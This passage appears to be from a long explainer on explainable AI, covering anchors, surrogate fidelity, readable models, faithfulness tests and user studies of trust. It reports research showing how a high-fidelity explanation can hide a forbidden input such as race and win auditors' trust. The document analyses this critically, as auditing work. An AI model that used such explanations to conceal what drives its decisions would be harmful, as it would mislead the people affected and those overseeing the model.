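An anchor, a short rule that explains a model's prediction, can apply to very few cases. For three models trained on loan data, the anchors' average precision (how often the model made the same prediction when the rule applied) was between 96.7% and 99.7%, and their average coverage (the share of cases to which the rule applied) was between 17% and 29%. For models that predict rearrest, precision was 93.4% to 95.8%, but coverage was only 1% to 7%. A simulated reader who applied each LIME explanation to every new case correctly predicted the model's output between 66% and 81% of the time across all the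 datasets. Using more anchors makes the explanation longer but covers more cases. For one of the rearrest models, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half.

Anchor rules work worst for borderline cases. One man had an estimated 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and almost any change to his details would have flipped the prediction. His anchor had nine conditions, including his race, age band and blue-collar job, so it did little more than describe him. Yet people who just miss a threshold probably have the most reason to ask for an explanation. Broad rules are also harder to find for complex models. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports relatively high coverage for anchors of single trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex way of combining trees.

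### Fidelity against size, measured

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare over six months, using 25 facts recorded when the patients entered a trial. They made 24 more models by planting faults in copies of the first eight. They then had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, write a formula imitating each of the 32 models, working only from that model's predictions. GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for an analyst's.

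For models that output a number, researchers often measure agreement with R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. The C statistic in the table measures how well the unaltered model predicts death. It is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

| Kind of model | C statistic | R², GPT-6 Astra's formulas | R², analyst's formulas |
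|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 0.794 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine (mostly a sum of one curve per input) | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.789 | 0.941 | 0.925 |

Across all the models, R² averaged 0.976 for the longer formulas and 0.959 for the shorter ones. Tripling the length recovered about two-fifths of the variation the shorter ones had missed, although the two authors also chose different terms, so length may not be the only cause. The longer formulas were still off by an average of about 3 percentage points for a patient whose risk was near 50%, and by nearly 7 points if the model was a neural network. The neural networks were the hardest models to describe and predicted no better than the others.

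Neither formula would help a patient. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but reason about only four or five that interact. The steepest losses probably occur between 42 terms and five, a range Liu and Yang did not test.

In other recent work, the loss grew as the model got deeper. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted local surrogates to networks of increasing depth on five datasets. The fit of the weighted sums fell sharply as layers were added, and that of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell after two or three layers. A tree-shaped neural network fitted the deeper networks much better, but it is harder for a layperson to follow.

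Some rule sets give no answer for certain cases, so shortening them can reduce coverage rather than accuracy. *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracted rules from five networks that predict income. Compact rule sets covered 78% to 90% of test cases and gave the correct answer for 86% to 87% of those. Larger sets covered 90% to 96% but were slightly less accurate, at 84.5% to 86.3%.

Few researchers have measured explanations in words this way. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler did so in *Evolving Explanations* (2026), asking how detailed a description of a formula must be for a reader to reconstruct the formula. One copy of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, described a formula at one of five levels of detail, from a single sentence about the overall trend to a full account of every term. A second copy had to recover the formula from the text. An explanation passed if the two formulas never differed by more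 than 2% of the data's standard deviation on 200 random inputs. If it failed, the first copy wrote a more detailed one.

Of 250 runs, 57% passed by the second level, which requires each term and the direction of its effect, and 70% passed by the third. Another 14% needed one of the two most detailed levels, and 16% never passed. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.28). For four of the five datasets, the language model's inconsistency mattered more than differences between formulas.

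This is only somewhat encouraging for short explanations. The formulas had just 3 to 17 components. A list of terms and directions doesn't determine a formula's coefficients, so many texts that passed at the second level probably included numbers the prompt hadn't requested. The second copy could also try again after learning how far off its first answer was, which ordinary readers can't do. No one has tested whether a person could use the texts.

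Even when an explanation scores high on fidelity, the small part it leaves out may be the reason someone chose the complex model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that matched a network closely but lost its predictive advantage over a simple model. Some predicted worse than a straight-line formula fitted directly to the data.

### An average hides who bears the error

In the example above, explanation (B) agrees with the lender's model on 97% of all applicants, but on only 70% of those in region 7. An exchange rate of 0.05 justified dropping the exception when the error was averaged over all applicants, but the rate would have to be above 0.30 if the lender counted only applicants from region 7.

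The explanation also makes the lender look fairer than it is. If scores are distributed alike in every region, (B) implies equal approval rates, but the true rate in region 7 is 30 percentage points lower. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. The surrogate's gap in approval rates between two groups differs from the real gap by the difference between its average errors for the two groups, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative.

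Balagopalan and colleagues then looked for such differences in real data. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets and explained them with four methods, including LIME and small decision trees. The last two columns below show how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the model was a neural network.

| Prediction | People | Groups compared | LIME | Small tree |
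|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Two sexes | 6.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Five racial groups | 21.4 points | 11.5 points |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Two sexes | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Two racial groups | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

Average fidelity for the local methods was above 85% throughout, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the differences between groups. These differences were large on two datasets and slight on the other two, and with LIME they never exceeded 2 points when the model was a logistic regression. The group with lower fidelity can be the majority. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes and was 6.9 points below the average for the worse-served sex, which implies that this sex made up about two-thirds of the sample.

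Shortening seems to be part of the cause. SHAP, another method of feature attribution, showed no gaps when it used every input, because its scores then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted it to fewer features, and LIME's gaps also grew as its lists got shorter.

The researchers' attempts to reduce the gaps only partly worked. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three datasets, but not on the reoffending data. Training small trees on equal numbers of examples from each group mostly made little difference.

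An easier improvement is to report how fidelity varies across cases. In *ReasonX* (2026), each end point of a surrogate tree has its own estimate of how often the black box agrees with the tree there, so readers can see the figure for cases like their own. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of cases with an acceptable fit and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. For the lender, that would mean printing "70% in region 7" beside "97% overall".

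### Using a model simple enough to show

Rudin's solution is to stop making shortened copies. If the model itself fits on a card, people can read the model and nothing is lost. Her main example is a set of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
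- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty, λ, for each rule, and it proved in under a minute that no other rule list has a lower total.

According to Rudin, the three rules produce false alarms and missed arrests about as often as COMPAS, the secret commercial score, which uses more than 130 inputs. The rules are also easy to explain exactly. "You have more than three prior offences" is a complete reason for a prediction of arrest, and it holds for every defendant with such a record. A judge can see that the rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves it out too, but many judges may not know that. Long questionnaires are also more prone to clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain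 at least one mistake.

Rudin denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions considerably.

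Broader comparisons mostly support her for data in tables. In a benchmark on 90 such datasets, researchers limited the readable models to seven rules, branches or coefficients. The best black box still beat the best readable model on 62 of the datasets, but usually by a small margin. Each type of model won by a wide margin on a few datasets. Training the readable model to imitate the black box instead of fitting the original data helped slightly on average.

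*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* compared seven additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results, with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict tradeoff. In *XNNTab* (2025), the loss from using a readable model varied by dataset. On five of seven datasets, the better of a decision tree and a logistic regression scored within 0.05 of the best black box on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other two, it fell short by 0.10 and 0.19.

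These comparisons may already be somewhat out of date. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that large networks pretrained on many tables now perform about as well as boosted trees, though in late 2025 they were worth using only for very small datasets. The benchmark behind that post did not include logistic regression, so it doesn't show how far ahead of readable models the networks are.

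Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require the seller to publish the accuracy of readable alternatives. She expects resistance, because a company would struggle to charge per use for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Readable models also take more skill and computing time to build. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

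### Where readable models fall short

A model described as "inherently interpretable" may still be hard to understand. The inventors of LIME pointed out that nobody can follow a weighted sum of hundreds of features, even if every weight is visible. Billa and colleagues judged readability only by proxies such as tree size, because they saw no objective way to compare different kinds of model. *XNNTab* classes its own neural network as fully interpretable, and that network nearly closes the largest gap just mentioned, scoring 0.634 against 0.638, but these scores don't measure whether a loan applicant could follow it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of policy decisions in which supposedly interpretable models were no easier to explain than black boxes.

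Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, asked 201 medical students to rate how well five kinds of model explained their predictions. The students rated linear regression below both a decision tree and a random forest of 100 trees, which most researchers would call a black box. These ratings did not follow the smooth curve that textbooks often draw, on which models get less explainable as they get more accurate, with linear regression at the readable end. Herm and colleagues suggest that the tree and the forest did equally well because both came with a picture of a tree, which would mean the students were rating the picture more than the model.

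In the same study, using a readable model sacrificed much less accuracy for heart disease than for brain scans. When predicting heart disease from 13 facts about each patient, the decision tree was right 73.9% of the time and a deep neural network 84.4%. For brain scans, the figures were 58.0% and 89.5%. About 55% of the scans showed no tumour, so the tree did little better than someone who always answers "no tumour". The students, who did not know how accurate the models were, still rated the tree's explanations well above the network's.

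People can also misuse a model they can read perfectly. The three rules give the model's exact predictions, but they don't show that every 19-year-old man will be arrested, or that his age would be the cause. Clarity may also encourage too much trust. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to trust a bad model, even when it was clearly wrong.

A model that experts can read may still need a summary for everyone else. A statistician can understand Liu and Yang's logistic regression, but the analyst's formulas, which had the same form, ran to 42 terms. A patient would need a shorter version, and someone would again have to decide what to leave out. Rudin notes that one way to reduce this problem is to build a large set of rules so that only a few apply to any one person. The whole model may then be too long to read, but each person's explanation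 is short and exact.

Nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does. Rudin's strongest cases for readable models use data in tables, and "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" noted in 2018 that hardly any readable system of rules suited text or images, because the number of possible features is so large. A lender that lets a language model decide on loans has no readable model to use instead, but it could use the language model only to extract the income and debts from an applicant's letter and make the decision with a published formula. The only opaque step would then be one whose output the applicant can check.

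## Why is a convincing explanation not the same as a faithful one?

Explanation (D), "You have not been in your job long enough", may well be the most convincing of the four the lender could send to the applicant in region 7. Many lenders care about job tenure, and someone who has just changed jobs would believe this explanation at once. But this lender's model has no input for time in a job, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful. The applicant can't see the model and so has no way to notice.

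### What human judges can rate

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should never measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need it. Everyone else can only compare it with what they would expect, so they rate its plausibility instead. Comparing the explanation with ones written by people fails for the same reason. Annotators can say why they would call a film review positive, but the model may have reached that answer another way. This comparison works worst when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a mistake has to include the bad reasoning behind it.

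Jacovi and Goldberg mention text generators that learn from explanations people have written. These generators learn to produce plausible explanations, like those a person might give for a decision, but their training does not guarantee any link between the explanation and the model's computation.

Checking whether an explanation helps people with a task does not establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that shows a heat map, a display that colours the words of a text by their supposed importance. The heat map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighted text has nothing to do with how the model decides, but users soon learn to distrust answers that seem to depend on punctuation. Suppose the task has yes-or-no answers and the model gets 80 out of 100 right.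 A user who always accepts its answer also scores 80, while one who reverses the answer whenever punctuation is highlighted scores 100.

A real system couldn't do this so neatly, since it would have to detect its own errors. But if explanations look even slightly more sensible when the model is right, they will improve users' results, whether or not they are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third quality beside plausibility and faithfulness.

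Experiments also show that plausibility and faithfulness don't always improve together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods that use explanations to steer models away from misleading shortcuts in the data. Two of the methods made explanations more plausible fairly consistently, but improved their score on a faithfulness test less reliably. A third made models more robust to the shortcuts but lowered that score.

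### Perfect fidelity, wrong reason

Measuring fidelity requires no human ratings, because a program can count how often the explanation and the model agree. But high fidelity doesn't establish faithfulness either. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that predicts rearrest from race, when the model it imitates uses only age and criminal history. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook this kind of surrogate for a faithful explanation when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. ProPublica had fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with other inputs.

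Such a result could arise when the surrogate can't match the shape of the model. Suppose the model's scores rise steeply for very young defendants, but the surrogate can only fit a straight line to age. It will then underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. If one racial group includes more of them, the surrogate can correct part of the error by adding points for race, even though the model gives race no weight.

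Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect fidelity doesn't rule out the opposite mistake, in which the explanation hides an input that the model does use. Their proof constructs an example:

1. Each case has two inputs, x₁, which the model may use, and x₂, which it may not. The values of x₁ follow a bell curve around 0, and x₂ always equals x₁.
2. The black box B answers 1 if x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so it uses only the forbidden input.
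3. The explanation E answers 1 if x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so it mentions only the permitted input.
4. The error L(E, B) is the share of cases in which E and B give different answers. Since x₁ = x₂ in every case, x₁ ≥ 0 exactly when x₂ ≥ 0, and the error is 0.
5. Fidelity is 1 − L(E, B) = 1.

Someone who would accept a model based on x₁ but reject one based on x₂ will approve of B after reading E, even though B uses x₂. E gives the wrong reason for every decision, but a fidelity score can't reveal this because E predicts all the decisions correctly. The two functions would give opposite answers whenever one input was negative and the other was not, but no such case ever occurs.

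This can matter a great deal to an applicant. Suppose everybody in region 7, and nobody else, banks at the lender's Riverside branch. The explanation "Customers of our Riverside branch need a score of 40" then predicts every decision perfectly. But a refused applicant who moves their account to another branch will be refused again, because the model uses the address.

Correlations between real inputs are rarely perfect, and Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a second theorem that covers imperfect ones. Suppose the best explanation of a model disagrees with it in 2% of cases, and the closest model that doesn't use the forbidden inputs disagrees with the original in 3%. Suppose also that leaving those inputs out of an explanation of this second model adds 1 percentage point to the explanation's error. Then some explanation that hides the forbidden inputs disagrees with the original model in at most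 2 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 9% of cases, which is low enough for users who tolerate 10%.

The loss of fidelity can be much smaller in practice. From records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender. An explanation that included both agreed with the model on 98.9% of test cases. Another replaced them with prior jail time and missed court dates, and agreed on 98.2%. A regulator who required 95% fidelity would have accepted either, but the second won far more trust in their user study.

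### Testing faithfulness without human judges

Changing one input while holding the others fixed would expose the Riverside explanation: if the account moves and the address stays the same, the decision doesn't change. Two of the most common tests of faithfulness are based on this idea. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as follows, where s(x) is the model's confidence in its answer for case x, and R is the set of inputs that the explanation names:

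comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive, and an explanation attributes this to the words "delightful" and "moving". If deleting both words lowers the confidence to 40%, the explanation's comprehensiveness is 0.50, the size of the drop. If the model is still 85% confident when given only those two words, sufficiency is 0.05, again the drop from 90%. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

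Both tests assume that inputs contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. This assumption fails when one input can substitute for another. If either "delightful" or "moving" alone would have been enough for the model to reach its answer, deleting only one of them changes nothing. An explanation that names only "delightful" then gets a comprehensiveness score of zero, even though the word supported the answer.

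Inputs that matter only in combination cause a different problem, which Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse. By law, a notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and these must accurately describe factors the lender really considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either factor in the pair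 would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the applicant would not learn from the notice that it was worth checking.

It's also unclear what "removing" an input means. A word can be deleted from a text, but an applicant's income has to be replaced with another value, and the choice of value can change the conclusion. Setting the income of the applicant in region 7 to 0 gives a score of −15, still a refusal, so income seems not to matter. Setting it to an average of, say, 60 gives a score of 45, an approval, so income seems decisive. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!: Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) acknowledges that no single treatment of missing inputs captures a model's behaviour, and tests explanations under several.

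Removal can also create cases unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may then respond to their strangeness instead of to the missing information. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this effect for models that read documents. In *DocXEval*, they replaced between 10% and 80% of the inputs with various neutral values and measured how well the models still performed, to help choose among those values. But some strangeness is unavoidable when inputs always occur together. The test that exposes the Riverside explanation requires an applicant who lives in region 7 and banks elsewhere, but there are no such applicants.

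A third kind of test checks whether similar cases with similar outcomes get similar explanations. It assumes that the model processes similar cases in similar ways, but thresholds break this assumption. Take two applicants who both earn 44 and owe 30, one in region 6 and the other just across the border in region 7. Both score 29 and are refused, but the first falls short by 1 and the second by 11. A faithful explanation has to change abruptly at the border, so the test would penalize it. An explanation that never changes, such as "Your score depended on your application", would fully satisfy the test. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the test more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would require checking nearly every possible case.

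Fidelity also rests on the assumption that two models which always give the same answers must reason in the same way. Lakkaraju and Bastani's example shows that this assumption is false.

A bad explanation must be able to fail any test used to check it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this condition and cites a simple test, which is to scramble the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model had learned. Some popular tests don't meet the condition for certain methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one test checks only whether the scores for the inputs add up to the change in the model's output. Methods designed to make the scores add up pass it automatically.

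### Do the tests agree with one another?

Shanklin and colleagues prove that they need not, using a model with four inputs that gives the case being explained a score of 20. Each of three explanations assigns a number to every input and is counted as naming the two inputs with the highest numbers. The last column shows each explanation's infidelity, the average squared gap between those numbers and the real effects of removing each input alone.

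| Inputs named | Score lost when they are removed (higher is better) | Score left when only they remain (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 7 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 6 | 28 |

Each explanation does better on one test. Removing input 1 alone lowers the score by 12 points, far more than removing any other single input, so the first explanation is exactly right about single removals. But inputs 1 and 2 are almost useless by themselves, because the model combines its inputs.

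Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to tests checking different meanings of an explanation, not to measurement error. "Inputs 3 and 4 mattered most" could mean that the answer depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that their numbers predict what small changes would do. They conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. A refusal notice, for example, should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because it has to show where the application fell short.

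Faithfulness tests agree only partly when applied to real models. Saifullah and colleagues compared how different tests ranked explanation methods across eight datasets and four models. Five tests, including sufficiency and one that removes inputs in order of importance, produced similar rankings. Infidelity showed no correlation with any other test, and neither did monotonicity, which checks that the model's confidence keeps rising as inputs are added in order of importance. Saifullah and colleagues call both unreliable, partly because neither found statistically significant differences between the methods. That is a stronger reason to doubt them than their disagreement with the other tests. The agreement among the other tests is also weaker evidence than it appears, because tests that all remove inputs share the same assumptions and can be wrong together.

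*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tried a test of another kind, which turns an explanation into a predictor and measures how well it reproduces the model's output on new cases. Within 1,040 separate comparisons of four methods, the rankings had average correlations of only 0.45 and 0.43 with two established tests, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This test can also show that a model's inputs interact so much that no simple sum of scores could have described it, which is useful to know before blaming the explanation. (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper, applies a related prediction test to language models' accounts of themselves.)

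Researchers still have some reason to prefer comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them because an earlier comparison of six measures found that these two favoured more faithful explanations. However, that comparison checked how often each measure rated a faithful explanation above a random one, which is an easy test.

### Faithful, and still misleading

An explanation can even be faithful by construction and still mislead people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses models in which one part selects words from a text and a second part predicts an answer from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part received nothing else.

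But the first part may already have determined the answer. One of their examples is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The first part could determine the answer from the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed", which leads the second part to the same answer. A reader would see a sensible reason for the answer but wouldn't learn that it was based on "Iran".

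The selection can also carry a hidden signal, for example by highlighting the start of a text for one answer and the end for another. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess the model's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For news articles in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the models used the signal, but nothing in their design prevented it. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that faithfulness is not enough, and that an explanation must also be true as people will naturally understand it.

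Their proposal to grade faithfulness by task or by decision, rather than treat it as present or absent, fits these findings well. But the tests measure different things, so a grade means little without the name of the test. In the four-input example, the explanation that names inputs 2 and 3 ranks first or second of the three, depending on the column. A lender could report something more specific, such as "for 96% of refused applicants, correcting the factor we named would have led to approval". Even a high grade of this kind is an average over applicants, and it doesn't excuse an explanation that hides a forbidden input.

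### Do lay users need faithfulness at all?

Some researchers think the pursuit of faithfulness has produced explanations that few people can use. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose what they call Explanatory AI. Conventional explanations answer "How did the algorithm decide?", which suits developers and auditors. Meske and colleagues argue that lay users want to know "Why does this make sense?" and need an answer in terms of their own work. A nurse who reads that kidney function contributed +0.15 to a recommended dose still doesn't know why the dose is medically sensible.

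Researchers interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care and interviewed six AI experts. The nurses wanted concrete examples, plain language and advice that sounded like a colleague's, and none asked how an algorithm worked. One observation note reads "technical transparency is irrelevant when users don't understand the concepts behind it anyway". The sample is small, and much of what the nurses wanted was help with documentation and training. Someone who wants to contest a refused loan has more reason than these nurses to care what the model did.

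Meske and colleagues accept most of what Jacovi and Goldberg would require. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation leads to too much trust where the stakes are highest. When an explanation accompanies a decision model, the factors it presents as decisive must have been decisive, and it must never include reasons that the model doesn't support. They don't require completeness, so the explanation may leave out computational steps and minor factors. (D) would also fail by their rules.

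Their proposal leaves more room for error when an explanation has no decision model behind it. Such an explanation has to match medical knowledge and its sources instead of a computation. That standard is reasonable for teaching a nurse how to apply a bandage. But if users take such an explanation as the reason a model recommended a particular dose, it could misinform them even if it is medically correct.

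Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, found that participants strongly preferred explanations in ordinary language. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews, then had a language model write explanations in those terms. One explanation was that a reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. The alternative highlighted the words that had most influenced the detector. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (language much better), 166 participants gave average ratings of 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness.

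These ratings measure plausibility. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test faithfulness, so nobody knows whether the detector responded to the two gifts or to something else. The separate ratings may also reflect little more than one overall impression, since satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99.

Naveed and colleagues describe the result as an "epistemic double bind". Users may find explanations that stick to the model's computation arbitrary and not use them, while the explanations they find helpful may have only a weak connection to what the model did. Naveed and colleagues also warn that a display of highlighted words can give a false sense of understanding. Their participants wanted to know both why the detector had flagged the review and why the review was fake, and often treated these as one question. The answers can differ, because a detector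 may correctly flag a review for a bad reason. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend testing every explanation against both the model and the evidence that people can see for themselves.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is worth measuring for some purposes, as long as nobody mistakes it for faithfulness. The double bind may also be weaker than its name suggests, because the experiment compared only one kind of highlighting with one kind of narrative, and did not include a narrative checked against the detector. For simple models, at least, an explanation can satisfy both demands. "With a debt of 20 instead of 30, you would have got the loan" is in plain language and true of the lender's model.

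## Can non-experts tell when an explanation is inaccurate?

Several experiments have tested whether lay users who can't inspect a model notice when an explanation of it is wrong. Whether they do depends a good deal on what else they can see.

### A bail model that used race

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 41 law students to judge their bail model, which used race and gender. All the students knew at least something about how courts decide on bail. In an earlier survey, they and six others had marked which of the 37 available inputs such a model should use. The respondents were clearest that race and gender should be left out, and they considered prior jail time and missed court dates the most relevant.

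The model was a set of rules, some of which applied only to African American defendants, and one of those rules classified men who did not pay rent as risky. Because the rules were readable, Lakkaraju and Bastani could show the model itself to some of the students. The other students each saw one of three explanations. All the students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

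| What the students saw | Fidelity | Names race and gender | Names jail time and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Trust depended on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. Students who learned about them rejected the model and most of the others accepted it, which was sensible given what they had read. Fidelity can't account for the differences, because it was above 97% for every explanation, and the explanation with the highest fidelity was trusted least. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but it doesn't seem to have helped, perhaps because such a warning doesn't tell readers what is missing.

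The groups were very small. The 41 people were divided into four groups of about ten, and 9.1% is one person in eleven. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is still much too large to be chance, but one or two students could account for the difference between 70% and 88%, so it is only weak evidence that naming the approved inputs increases trust.

The remaining six students from the survey could use an interactive tool to ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and see rules broken down by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. That is encouraging, but with so few people, the true share who would trust it could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The survey had also given these students a reason to ask about race, whereas a refused applicant in region 7 who has never heard of regional thresholds would probably not think to ask about them.

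Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations contained nothing that looked wrong. Their experiment therefore shows that people miss omissions they have no way to notice, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a visible error.

### Making the explanation worse on purpose

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, gave some of their participants explanations that were obviously poor. The 286 people whose answers they kept first marked 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive. They then marked 15 "very similar" tweets, which were actually the same ones, with a model's verdict beside each. The model was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets, depending on the group. (The worst one had learned from reversed labels.)

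Some groups saw only the verdict, while others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet. The faithful version highlighted the words that had influenced the model most, and the unfaithful version highlighted words at random. To check that the two versions differed, the researchers gave the models only the highlighted words. The models repeated their original verdict for at least 97% of tweets with faithful highlighting, and for 72% to 77% with random highlighting.

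The last column of the table shows how often people switched to the model's answer when their own was correct and the model's was wrong.

| Model's accuracy | Highlighting | Average trust rating | Followed the model into a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
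| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Only users of the model that was right 76% of the time trusted it less with random highlighting than with faithful highlighting. They also felt they understood it less, rating their understanding 2.9 on a five-point scale with random highlighting and 3.8 with faithful highlighting. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that this model's frequent mistakes made people more alert. Users of the most accurate model rated it the same with either kind of highlighting.

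People's behavior differed from what they reported. When the most accurate model made a mistake, people shown faithful highlighting followed it twice as often as people shown random highlighting. The quality of the explanation apparently did affect them, but by leading more of them into error. These figures are shaky because each person saw only one of this model's mistakes, which gives roughly thirty observations per group.

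Explanations that highlight random words are easy to recognize as inaccurate, since many of the words make no sense as reasons. A harder test would highlight words that sound offensive but didn't influence the model. Papenmeier and colleagues left that test for later research.

A smaller study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, found no effect of fidelity on trust. The researchers recruited 30 people, all university-educated, through their social networks. Participants predicted how well students would do at school, with the help of explanations that the researchers had altered by hand to match or contradict how much each input really mattered to a model. Trust ratings were about the same for accurate explanations, inaccurate ones and none.

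Wang and colleagues also report "behaviour-based trust", but they define it as the share of appropriate decisions, so it measures performance. People made more appropriate decisions with either kind of explanation than with none, and the two kinds did equally well. Accuracy may still matter, because a study of 30 people can easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers also asked participants to use the real importance of the inputs as well as the explanation, which could have hidden the harm done by an inaccurate one.

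### Does a less accurate explanation teach people less?

A person can trust a model without understanding it, or understand it without trusting it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding by asking 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions. The task used meaningless artificial line charts so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The AI sorted each chart into class A or class B based on one stretch of the line, which a heat map was supposed to highlight. The heat map covered exactly the right stretch for some participants and overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55% for others. Everyone practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

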